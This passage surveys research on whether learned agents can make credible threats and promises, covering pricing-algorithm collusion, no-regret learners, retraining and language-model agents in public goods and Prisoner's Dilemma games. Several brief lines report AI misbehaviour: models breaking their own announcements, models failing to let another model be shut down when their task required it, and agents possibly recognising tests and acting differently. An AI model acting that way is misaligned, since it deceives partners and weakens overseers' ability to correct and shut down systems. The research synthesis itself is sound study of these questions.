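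Later work used similar worlds. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the game HarvestPatch, in which a hit removes an agent for 50 steps, again without a direct reward or penalty. *SocialJax* (2025) provides a faster set of test environments for social dilemmas, including shared resources and public goods. The language-model fishery experiment from 2026 also allowed removal, but only by vote.

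Even agents with good memories might not learn to deter, because punishing lowers an agent's reward before it raises it. On the shared database, A loses 1 each time it restricts B, and it gains only after B has learned to cooperate. An independent learner may therefore stop restricting before B has changed its behaviour, much as the 12 agents stopped using the beam when it brought them nothing. Opponent shaping could help A keep punishing through this period, because a shaping agent counts the effect on B's learning as part of the return from punishing B.

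## Whether learned threats meet the credibility conditions

A rational agent's payoffs determine whether it would carry out a threat if defied and hold back if obeyed. A learned agent follows its policy, so the credibility of its threats depends on how training shaped its response in each case. Training usually gives an agent far more practice responding to obedience than to defiance.

### Why training neglects a threat that works

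Suppose A's threat to restrict defectors works so well that B always cooperates. A then never restricts B, and its training data contain no further defections. Reinforcement learning changes a behaviour only through the rewards that follow it, so A's response to a defection now depends on what A learned earlier or on its random starting values.

If B sometimes defects, A does get feedback on restricting B, but that feedback can weaken the threat. Each restriction lowers A's reward immediately, while B's later cooperation may come too late for the learning method to connect it with the restriction, or may benefit another agent that B meets next. In either case, A learns to restrict less often.

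A short calculation, which comes from none of the works cited here, shows how strong these effects are. Let A restrict B with probability p after a defection and with probability e after cooperation, and let f be the share of rounds in which B defects. Let g be A's net return from restricting a defector instead of letting the defection pass, and h its net return from restricting a cooperator. These decisions add

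fpg + (1 − f)eh

to A's average payoff. If A's training treats B's behaviour as fixed, the pressure on p is fg, the rate of defiance times the net return from punishing. The pressure on e is (1 − f)h.

For the shared database, h is −1. If training reflects only the immediate loss from restricting a defector, g is also −1. If it also reflects the cooperation that the restriction restores, which is worth 18 at a discount factor of 0.9, g is 17.

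| Rounds in which B defects | Pressure on p, immediate cost only | Pressure on p, with restored cooperation | Pressure on e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.8 |
| 2% | −0.02 | +0.34 | −0.98 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If B never defects, training doesn't directly push p up or down, but p can still drift as A learns other things, because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. A drift from 0.9 to 0.6 would not affect either agent's payoff. If p fell below 0.5, B would gain by defecting, but neither agent would find out until B tried it.

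A gets much more practice at holding back as promised. Each time B cooperates, A can learn that restricting B would be a waste, so a learned agent should keep this kind of promise more reliably than it carries out its threats. With reassignment, however, A gains 1 by taking B's work, so an agent that learns only from immediate rewards will learn to take the work even when B cooperates.

Rare defections can slowly destroy a threat. Suppose p starts at 0.9, each round of training changes it by 0.01 times the pressure, and B tries defecting in 2% of rounds. If A learns only from the immediate loss, p falls to 0.5 after 2,000 rounds. From then on B can gain by defecting, and if it defects every round, p reaches 0 after another 50 rounds.

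Opponent shaping can counteract this decay. If B's learning step is 0.01, the LOLA formula adds about 0.16 to the pressure at p = 0.9, far more than the 0.02 that A's loss from restricting subtracts. But the formula assumes that B can still learn to cooperate more. If B's remaining defections are only random exploration, A has nothing left to shape and the extra pressure disappears.

Judging by the third column of the table, a few defections can preserve a threat if training connects the punishment with the cooperation that follows. Developers who want a dependable threat could therefore deliberately make the other agent defect during training.

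### Price wars between pricing algorithms

The most detailed evidence about learned threats comes from simulated markets. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had two simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. Each firm could choose among 15 prices and tracked only the two prices from the previous round, which made 225 situations. The algorithms chose mostly at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated profit.

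Prices settled well above the one-shot Nash equilibrium. In the main setting, the firms gained about 85% of the extra profit that a full monopoly would have brought them.

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and his co-authors forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm responded with a cut of its own, though nobody had programmed either one to punish price cuts, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits.

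Calvano and his co-authors also checked whether the strategies were best responses to each other. In the situations that arise when both algorithms follow their strategies, both played best responses in about half of the runs, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. The algorithms very rarely met the standard of subgame perfection, which requires a best response in all 225 situations, whether or not they arise in play. Their average loss across all situations was only 1.8%, so by this measure most of the mistakes were small.

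Other results pointed to punishment. Algorithms without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only modest extra profits. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before returning to the old level. Calvano and his co-authors argued that a system that mechanically returned to its resting point would be unlikely to lower prices further first.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

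Later researchers questioned whether the price wars were really punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then switched off learning to examine the finished policies. They confirmed the original pattern, in which the algorithms carry out what looks like a threat. The rival cut its price after a forced undercut in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92%.

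However, a forced price increase had almost the same effect. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, even though it would have benefited from the increase. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. The finding does not rule out punishment, since the price cut could be part of a rule of punishing any departure from the agreed price, but that would be an odd rule for firms that wanted high prices.

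The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In 89% of pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 situations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and his co-authors had reported a similar figure, 92%, as a sign that the algorithms systematically restart cooperation. But even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

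The algorithms also failed to detect a rival that really did punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each algorithm with a program that charged a high price until the algorithm undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms had undercut the program. The researchers also wrote rules by hand that punished price cuts and fitted into a table of the same size, so the table format did not prevent the algorithms from learning such a rule.

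The most direct test of deterrence calculated the best possible reply to each frozen policy. Switching to this reply would have raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average, and both algorithms were already playing it in only one pair. Calvano and his co-authors had found only tiny losses, but as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that earlier test, it changed one price on the usual path and then let the algorithm return to its own strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test lets a firm plan a series of changes. A single undercut may be unprofitable because the firm handles the price war badly, while a firm that planned for the price war could profit from undercutting.

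Part of the difference came from training. When the researchers trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as Calvano and his co-authors had done, the average gain was 10.4%.

The calculation about defiance helps to explain these gaps. As random exploration fades, the algorithms encounter fewer situations and stop correcting their estimates for the others. In the original experiment, the algorithms tried each price in each situation about 20 times through random exploration alone, which was enough to replace the starting estimates. But much of this exploration happened while the rival was also choosing at random, so an algorithm could learn a response that suited the rival's early behaviour but not its final strategy.

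When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso spread the same amount of training over more possible prices, high prices became harder to sustain. Firms settled on average 64% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price with 15 possible prices, but only 23% with 200.

The algorithms' learned strategies were also specific to their partners. Firms that had trained together settled 67% of the way to the monopoly price, but this fell to 13% when the researchers paired them with strangers. Calvano and his co-authors had found a similar drop when the algorithms kept learning, followed by a partial recovery over tens of thousands of periods. A database agent that learned to deter B might therefore fail to deter B's replacement.

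Other work suggests that algorithms can learn a proper punishment rule. The pricing algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation with one period at the competitive price and then cooperate again, which made collusion more profitable for its competitors than deviating. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for Q-learning firms to adopt strategies of dropping to the competitive price after a deviation and then gradually raising prices again. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), a similar pattern appeared in the original setting but disappeared in one version where firms changed their prices at different times. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that concern about price wars contributed to high prices among pricing agents based on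 language models.

"Without deterrence" is a slight overstatement of the Q-learning results, because the price war makes a simple undercut unprofitable in nine out of ten pairs. But there is convincing evidence against a deliberate-looking rule that enforces high prices, because the algorithms respond in the same way to helpful and harmful moves and fail to try a better plan.

### Learners that cannot keep up a costly threat

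Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying algorithms whose behaviour they can prove theorems about. Many of these theorems concern regret, the difference between what an algorithm earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by everyone else. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do.

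*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a no-regret algorithm called exponential weights, which chooses actions at random but favours those that would have earned more in the past. With a suitable learning rate, its expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and h. For the Prisoner's Dilemma on the database, k is 2 and h is 5, so the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.08.

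Such an agent has to learn to defect. Whenever A cooperates, defecting would have earned it at least 1 more against the same move by B. A's average regret is therefore at least as large as the share of rounds in which it cooperated, and after 10,000 rounds that share can be at most about 8% on average. This measure of regret doesn't account for how B would have responded if A had behaved differently, which naive learners also ignore.

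The same argument applies to a threat that lowers A's own payoff when carried out. Each time A restricts B, A receives 1 less than it would have by never restricting. If B defects in every round, a no-regret A must eventually restrict it in only a tiny share of rounds, so B can defeat the threat by defecting for long enough.

A no-regret learner gives in to other agents' threats. If A has committed to restrict B whenever B defects, B earns more by cooperating and learns to do so, whether A also cooperates or uses the threat to extort B.

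According to Hartline, a committed opponent can manipulate many no-regret algorithms into giving it more than it would get from its best fixed strategy. Algorithms that meet the stricter standard of no "swap regret" prevent this. Under that standard, the learner could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with some other action. Hartline's survey connects this resistance to manipulation with current proposals for regulating pricing algorithms.

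### High prices without threats

Prices become competitive if all sellers use algorithms without swap regret, and some economists have proposed the absence of swap regret as a standard for non-collusive algorithms. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high if only one seller meets this standard.

In the simplest model studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, two sellers offer the same product at prices up to 1, and the cheaper one gets the sale. In the one-shot game, competition drives prices almost to zero. But if the first seller deploys a no-regret algorithm and the second then looks for the most profitable way to play against it, both provably earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, however close together the available prices are. This holds even if the second seller chooses its prices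 using fixed odds and so never responds to the first. The proven fractions are small, but numerical results suggest that buyers pay at least 74% of the monopoly price.

An example that is not from the paper shows how this can happen. The second seller picks its price at random, with probability 0.37/x of charging more than x for any x between 0.37 and 1, so it charges the full price of 1 in 37% of rounds. If the first seller charges x, it sells with probability 0.37/x and earns 0.37 on average, whatever x is. It gains nothing by cutting its price, so it may as well charge just under 1, and a slight change in the odds would make that its best choice. The second seller then makes the sale in the other 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although neither seller punishes the other.

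The first seller still restrains the second in one way. If the second always undercut it, the first would learn to charge less, and both would earn less. The first seller would lower its price to raise its own sales, so in Schelling's terms the second faces a warning rather than a threat. The paper's title is accurate only if "threat" has this narrow meaning, which excludes warnings. The distinction matters for learned agents because training strengthens a response that benefits the agent immediately but can weaken one that leaves it worse off.

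Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that such an arrangement can be stable. Whichever algorithm without swap regret the first seller uses, the second can choose prices with fixed odds such that neither seller gains by switching algorithms. This contradicts the common view among economists that prices stay high only because of threats or because someone fails to maximise profit.

The result depends on the two sellers behaving differently. If both use "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose an action that has done clearly worse on average, prices in this model become competitive. The result also depends on the game. In pricing, a seller's most profitable price depends on what its rival charges, so one seller can make a high price attractive to the other. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is best whatever the other agent does, so a no-regret learner won't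 learn to cooperate with an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability, however high.

High prices can also result from algorithms that learn in step. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tested several algorithms that learn only from the profits of the prices they try. One of them, UCB, chooses the price whose profit could plausibly be highest given the evidence so far. Prices stayed high when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB, but quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms. UCB doesn't use rivals' past prices, so it cannot follow a rule that punishes undercutting.

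These cases show that cooperation or collusion alone does not prove that agents are responding to a threat. In the database example, a researcher would have to freeze A's policy and calculate B's best plan twice, once with A able to restrict B and once without. A's threat can explain why B cooperates only if cooperating is B's best plan when A can restrict it but not when A can't. The researcher should also force B to defect and check that A restricts it, then force B to take an unusual but harmless action and check that A does not.

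### Who can retrain the agent?

Even a threat that passes these tests may not last. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that "a leader that can be retrained is not committed," where a leader is a player that commits to a strategy others see before they choose their own. A learned leader's credibility therefore depends on how its developers train and update it, which the game's payoffs do not show.

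One of Garrido-Merchán's examples illustrates what retraining can destroy. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader does better with top whatever the follower does, so without commitment it chooses top, the follower chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to choosing top half the time, the follower is indifferent between left and right. The usual assumption is that it chooses right, which gives the leader 3.5. But once the follower has settled on right, the leader's owner could raise this to 4 by retraining the leader always to choose top. A follower that expected this would choose left, and the leader would get 2 again.

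The same applies to A's threat on the database. If A's operator can retrain it, B has to consider what the operator wants. An operator that loses something with each restriction may prefer a version of A that ignores defections. A could also lose its threat by accident, for instance if the supplier of its underlying model releases an update that changes how A responds to a defection. If A keeps learning while in use, the threat may weaken without any outside intervention, since each restriction that lowers its reward may teach it to restrict less.

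Whether A's threat works also depends on who controls B's training. B's owner could train it to defect even when A restricts it, which would leave A with no reason to make the threat. An organisation that trained both agents could train them to cooperate without threats, so threats matter most between agents with different owners.

A's threat can deter B even if B is unsure whether A's policy has changed. Suppose A originally restricted every defection, and B believes with probability u that A's operator has since replaced it with a version that never does. B then expects a defection to be restricted with probability 1 − u, which deters B if u is at most 0.5. In the pricing model, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat deploying an algorithm as a commitment "at least in the short term". That assumption is reasonable for the database if updates are rare enough that B usually faces the policy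 it last observed.

People have dealt with similar doubts about one another through contracts and reputation. Garrido-Merchán notes that researchers have yet to work out how these methods would apply when the leader is a learning algorithm. An operator could, for example, sign a contract to pay a penalty if it retrained A without notice. Reputation is harder to use, because an agent's record is weak evidence of how its next version will behave.

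### A frozen policy as a commitment

However, a learned agent can arguably make stronger commitments than a person. People can change their minds when the time comes to carry out a threat, and no one can test beforehand what they will do. If A's policy is frozen, B's owner can run copies of it through thousands of simulated defections before deciding how B should behave. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights, the fixed parameters of a trained network, as a form of credible commitment.

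In the pricing experiments, such an inspection could be complete. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could follow both policies from each of the 225 situations and calculate the exact best reply. No one could examine a human negotiator this way. A large neural network can face too many situations to check them all, but its owner can still offer it for testing.

A few tests can be enough. B cooperates if A restricts at least half of all defections. If A restricted fewer than half, it would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of restricting all five defections in five independent tests, so that result would be fairly strong evidence that A meets the threshold. It is harder to make the simulated defections resemble real ones. A might respond differently to a defection in the middle of a long task, or it might recognise the test and behave differently in real use.

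B's owner would also have to verify that A is still running the policy that was tested. The protected processors described by Schlegel and Sun partly solve this problem. Someone other than A's operator would have to control updates, or the operator would have to announce them early enough for B's owner to repeat the tests. The operator must also be unable to lift restrictions by hand, since freezing A's policy does not constrain the people who run A.

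An agent with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour. The frozen agents of Weis and colleagues adapted to their partners during each game, and other agents learned to exploit this adaptation to extort them. An agent with a long memory could likewise impose restrictions after the first few defections, then learn within the same conversation or task to tolerate later ones. A test with only one defection would miss this change.

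Inspection also helps an opponent find weaknesses in a threat. Someone who could read the frozen pricing policies would discover that a single undercut was usually unprofitable, but that a planned series of price changes would raise profits by an average of 17.5%. If A's threat had similar weaknesses, B's owner could find them before the agents met and train B to exploit them.

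## Threats, promises and punishment among language-model agents

Researchers can test a language model much as B's owner would test A, by running it through thousands of short games. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 let one agent threaten another outright, but several measure what a threat depends on, such as whether agents do what they announced, whether they punish defectors at a loss to themselves, and whether others respond.

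### Broken promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with groups of three, four and five players. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its action in private. For every distinct combination of announcements, they asked each model five times and used its most common answer.

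On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2%), and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, least often (29.4%).

Some of these departures hurt the other players. In the public goods game, each player puts up to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, each token contributed returns 0.5 tokens to every player. A player that announced 5 tokens therefore gains 2.5 by contributing nothing, and each of the others loses 2.5.

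Other departures from what a player said it would do hurt nobody. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but all players lose 5 if nobody volunteers. If all three have said they will volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 without changing the others' payoffs. The models took profitable, harmless departures 72.9% of the time when they were available, compared with 38.4% for profitable departures that hurt the group.

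The overall figure is hard to interpret because the researchers assigned the announcements, including some that no sensible agent would make. In one game, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the others announce an effort of 1 and the model is assigned an announcement of 5, choosing 5 would earn it −7. Dropping to 1 would earn it 1 without reducing the others' payoffs. In *When Agents Lie*, where agents wrote their own announcements, Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcement in a game of this type.

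The prompts also instructed the models to maximise their own payout, and nobody could punish a broken promise. A model that ignored its announcement and took the best-paying action was following its instructions.

Many models seem to have ignored their announcements. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for more than 20,000 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness that a promise had been broken. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the explanations may understate the models' awareness.

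An agent that gives its own announcement no weight will carry out a threat only if doing so benefits it at the time. In the shared database case, A would announce that it restricts defectors but leave B unrestricted when B defects, because restricting B would lower A's payoff by 1. This is only an inference, since the experiment did not test announcements that depend on what another player does.

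### Why empty promises can still steady play

Messages with nothing to back them can still change how agents behave. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the shared database. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

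The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, four small, older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the switching came from Qwen and Granite, which usually changed their action every round. Often both agents cooperated, then both defected, then both cooperated again. Two tit-for-tat agents could not produce this pattern, because they never change their action if they both start with the same one.

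With messages, the agents also cooperated more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game, and earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points a round.

These results are compatible with the broken promises because an agent can act consistently without keeping its word. For example, an agent that promises to cooperate in each of ten rounds and always defects breaks ten promises without ever changing its action. Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents repeated their actions and did not check whether they kept their promises. Their agents also played ten rounds with the same partner, so a partner could respond to a broken promise in the next round, which was impossible in the one-round games.

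Some of the steadying effect may have little to do with promises. The researchers replayed recorded decisions and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text worked slightly better than the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the real message made almost no difference by itself, although Granite was much steadier over whole games with messages.

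An agent B facing a threat from agent A still benefits if A responds to defections the same way every time, because B can then learn the response from experience, whatever A announces.

### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a power much like restriction. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. In each round, every agent first chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Each group's contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

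Punishment on these terms can be cheap if the agents share the cost. Suppose all seven have joined the group with sanctions. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 15.4, because it keeps the 20 and loses only 4.6 from its share of the pool. If the other six each spent 1 token to punish it, it would lose 18, more than it gained. But each of the six would do better to let the others pay, so punishing is a social dilemma too.

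The models without extended reasoning cooperated well. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens a round on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment with a similar design (18.3). DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contributed between 13.7 and 14.9.

The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. By this measure, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, but the models without extended reasoning never did. Nor did o3-mini at its medium setting, which mostly contributed about half its tokens.

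The researchers ran the game five times for most models but only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting. Newer versions have since replaced all the models they tested.

People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, although it joined the group with sanctions 97.5% of the time.

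A successful threat would produce cooperation without any punishment, because nobody would have to carry it out. But GPT-4o might have cooperated even if punishment had been impossible. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agents in a game where nobody can punish.

The models' explanations suggest that the prospect of sanctions sometimes affected their choices. In one example, Llama expected a large contribution to influence how others would reward and punish. In another, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by pointing out that its group had no way to enforce cooperation. It joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, so its own choice usually meant that it could not be punished.

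### Punishing the wrong agents

Punishment did not help in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher that compared people with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the shared pot returned 0.4 to each player. A player could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. An agent gained 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20, so spending 4 tokens on punishment would have cancelled the gain.

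In the last round, the possibility of punishment raised people's contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

| Parameters (billions) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Extra punishment per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
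| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Without punishment, people usually contribute less with each round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Punishment therefore had less decline to prevent among the models, which may explain why it did not help them as much as it helps people. It does not explain why the models' contributions fell with punishment.

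At three of the six model sizes, the agents that contributed most also received the most punishment. On the shared database, B cooperates only if defecting makes a restriction much more likely. Punishment at these three sizes had the opposite effect on incentives, giving an agent that wanted to avoid it a reason to contribute less. This reversed incentive cannot fully explain the fall in contributions, because they fell most at 3 billion parameters, where punishment was almost unrelated to what the target had contributed.

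Among people, free riders who have been punished sometimes punish generous players in revenge. Among language-model agents, Teo found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next. Agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors even in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly. Punishment may be undercounted, because the software recorded any answer it could not parse as a decision not to punish.

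### Where punishment helped

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, reported that punishment reinforced cooperation. They simulated eight agents dining in two groups, each of which split its bill. Each agent could order a budget or a premium meal, then scold those who chose premium. Scolding carried a penalty for the target and usually a smaller one for the scolder.

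The researchers wrote one of four strategies into each agent's prompt:

- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then cooperates from then on.
- A moralist always cooperates and punishes both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

Punishment was almost certain to work under these instructions, because three of the strategies never defect and the fourth stops defecting after one punishment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can follow a rule for punishing than that they would adopt one themselves. This is still encouraging for the shared database, since A's owner could write the rule into A's instructions. In the tests of surrogate goals, models were also told when to give in to a threat.

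Agents could also copy strategies that earned more. After a meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and took over the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))),

where β sets how strongly the difference matters. With equal payoffs the probability is 50%. If β is 1 and the other agent earned 1 more, it is 73%.

Copying of this kind can undermine punishment. A cooperator-punisher loses some of its payoff each time it scolds, while an easy-going cooperator next to it avoids that loss, so agents tend to copy the one that doesn't punish. Moralists offset this by reducing the payoff of agents that don't punish.

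### Leaving punishment to a contract or mediator

An owner could instead leave punishment to a contract or mediator. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repeated play and reputation in four social dilemmas. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Newer models have replaced most of these too. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

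With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This included models without extended reasoning, so defection does not require it. The instructions may explain part of the difference from the 2025 public goods experiment, where the prompts gave the agents no goal.

In the repeated version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The threat to defect forever after a defection can sustain cooperation in this game if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

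In the versions with reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record. In one of these versions, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the versions with a mediator or a contract, each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and they all played under the winning proposal.

The table shows how far each mechanism moved average payoffs from universal defection (0%) toward full cooperation (100%). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more.

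| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but universal defection is also an equilibrium under each, so the differences in results come from how the models play. Contracts and mediation did best, and both carry out punishment automatically, whereas repetition and reputation require the agents to punish one another themselves. Mediation's lead over repetition is less certain, because the figure for repetition has a margin of 14 points either way.

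When the models had information about a partner's reputation, they carried out something like a deterrent threat but failed to keep the matching promise to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

More information about past behaviour made cooperation slightly worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, even though the agents then had less to gain from a good record. These results suggest that the models did not weigh future rewards in the way the theory assumes.

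Contracts were easier for the models to use well. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In a game where one player had to trust another with an investment, most models proposed such contracts only 50–67% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, as long as the agents vote for it.

GPT-4o sometimes correctly identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice, but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to use the mediator their group had chosen, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts.

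Contracts benefited some models more than others. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because contracts can move payoffs from one agent to another. Claude averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Every model gained on average compared with having no mechanism, so contracts were a Pareto improvement over that baseline, but Claude earned much less than it would have from full cooperation without payments.

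### Replacing and removing agents

The simulation of users switching models works somewhat like shutting down the less successful agents. At each step, models that earn more than average become more common and the others rarer. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, this eliminates cooperative models such as GPT-4o, and everyone's payoff falls. With repetition, contracts or mediators, the remaining population cooperates almost all the time.

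The models did not know about the switching and could not change their behaviour to avoid it, so in Schelling's terms it was force rather than a threat. The result is therefore not evidence that the prospect of replacement deters defection.

Exclusion can also be milder than removal. Agents could stop trading with a defector or temporarily suspend its access, and shut it down only if that failed. The threat of shutdown would remain, and the defector could still comply. In the reputation games, agents could not refuse a partner, so their only response to a partner's bad record was to defect.

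The language-model fishery came closer to real exclusion. Its agents could pass a law to remove a member, but they almost never did. A group that seldom uses this power may not deter anyone unless its members believe that a serious enough defection would lead the group to vote for removal.

None of these experiments let a single agent suspend, remove or reassign another. Tested models have also often failed to let another model be shut down when their task required them to. This weakens an owner's threat of shutdown if the owner relies on such models to carry it out.

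### What the games can show about real agents

Changing the name of a sanction can affect agents' contributions more than adding the sanction does. Teo described the same sanction as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". At 14 billion parameters, agents contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round under "punishment" but only 5.9 under "points". In the main experiment, which used "deduction", the option to punish lowered contributions at that size by 2.2 tokens, less than half this difference. At 7 billion parameters, agents contributed 16.0 tokens when the sanction was called a "fee", slightly more than the 15.6 they contributed without any sanction.

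The setting of a game can have similar effects. Lorè and colleagues presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter of international relations. Messages made agents steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. They made agents less steady in five, all of which involved social or team settings. An operator that wants to know whether A's threat will work would therefore have to test it in the wording and setting the agents will encounter.

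Models may also recognise famous games from their training. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training text. Leaving out the game's name, as Lorè and colleagues did, may not prevent recognition if the prompt still shows the familiar payoff table. One of Shi and colleagues' prompts named the El Farol Bar, the setting of a well-known problem in economics.

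A model can recognise a type of game without working out what to do in it. Teo's largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, consistent with the theory of repeated games. But it almost always kept contributing as usual when told in the prompt that the current round was the last. Cooperation among such agents would not unravel from the final round, though Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark do defect at the end.

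The stakes in all these games are low because a model can't use the tokens it wins, and losing them doesn't stop it from completing a task. On a real database, a restriction might prevent B from finishing work for its owner, so B might respond more strongly to the threat or look for a way around the restriction. A more realistic test would give two agents work that depends on the same database and let one restrict the other. Researchers could then count how often it does so after the other agent defects and how often after the other agent cooperates.
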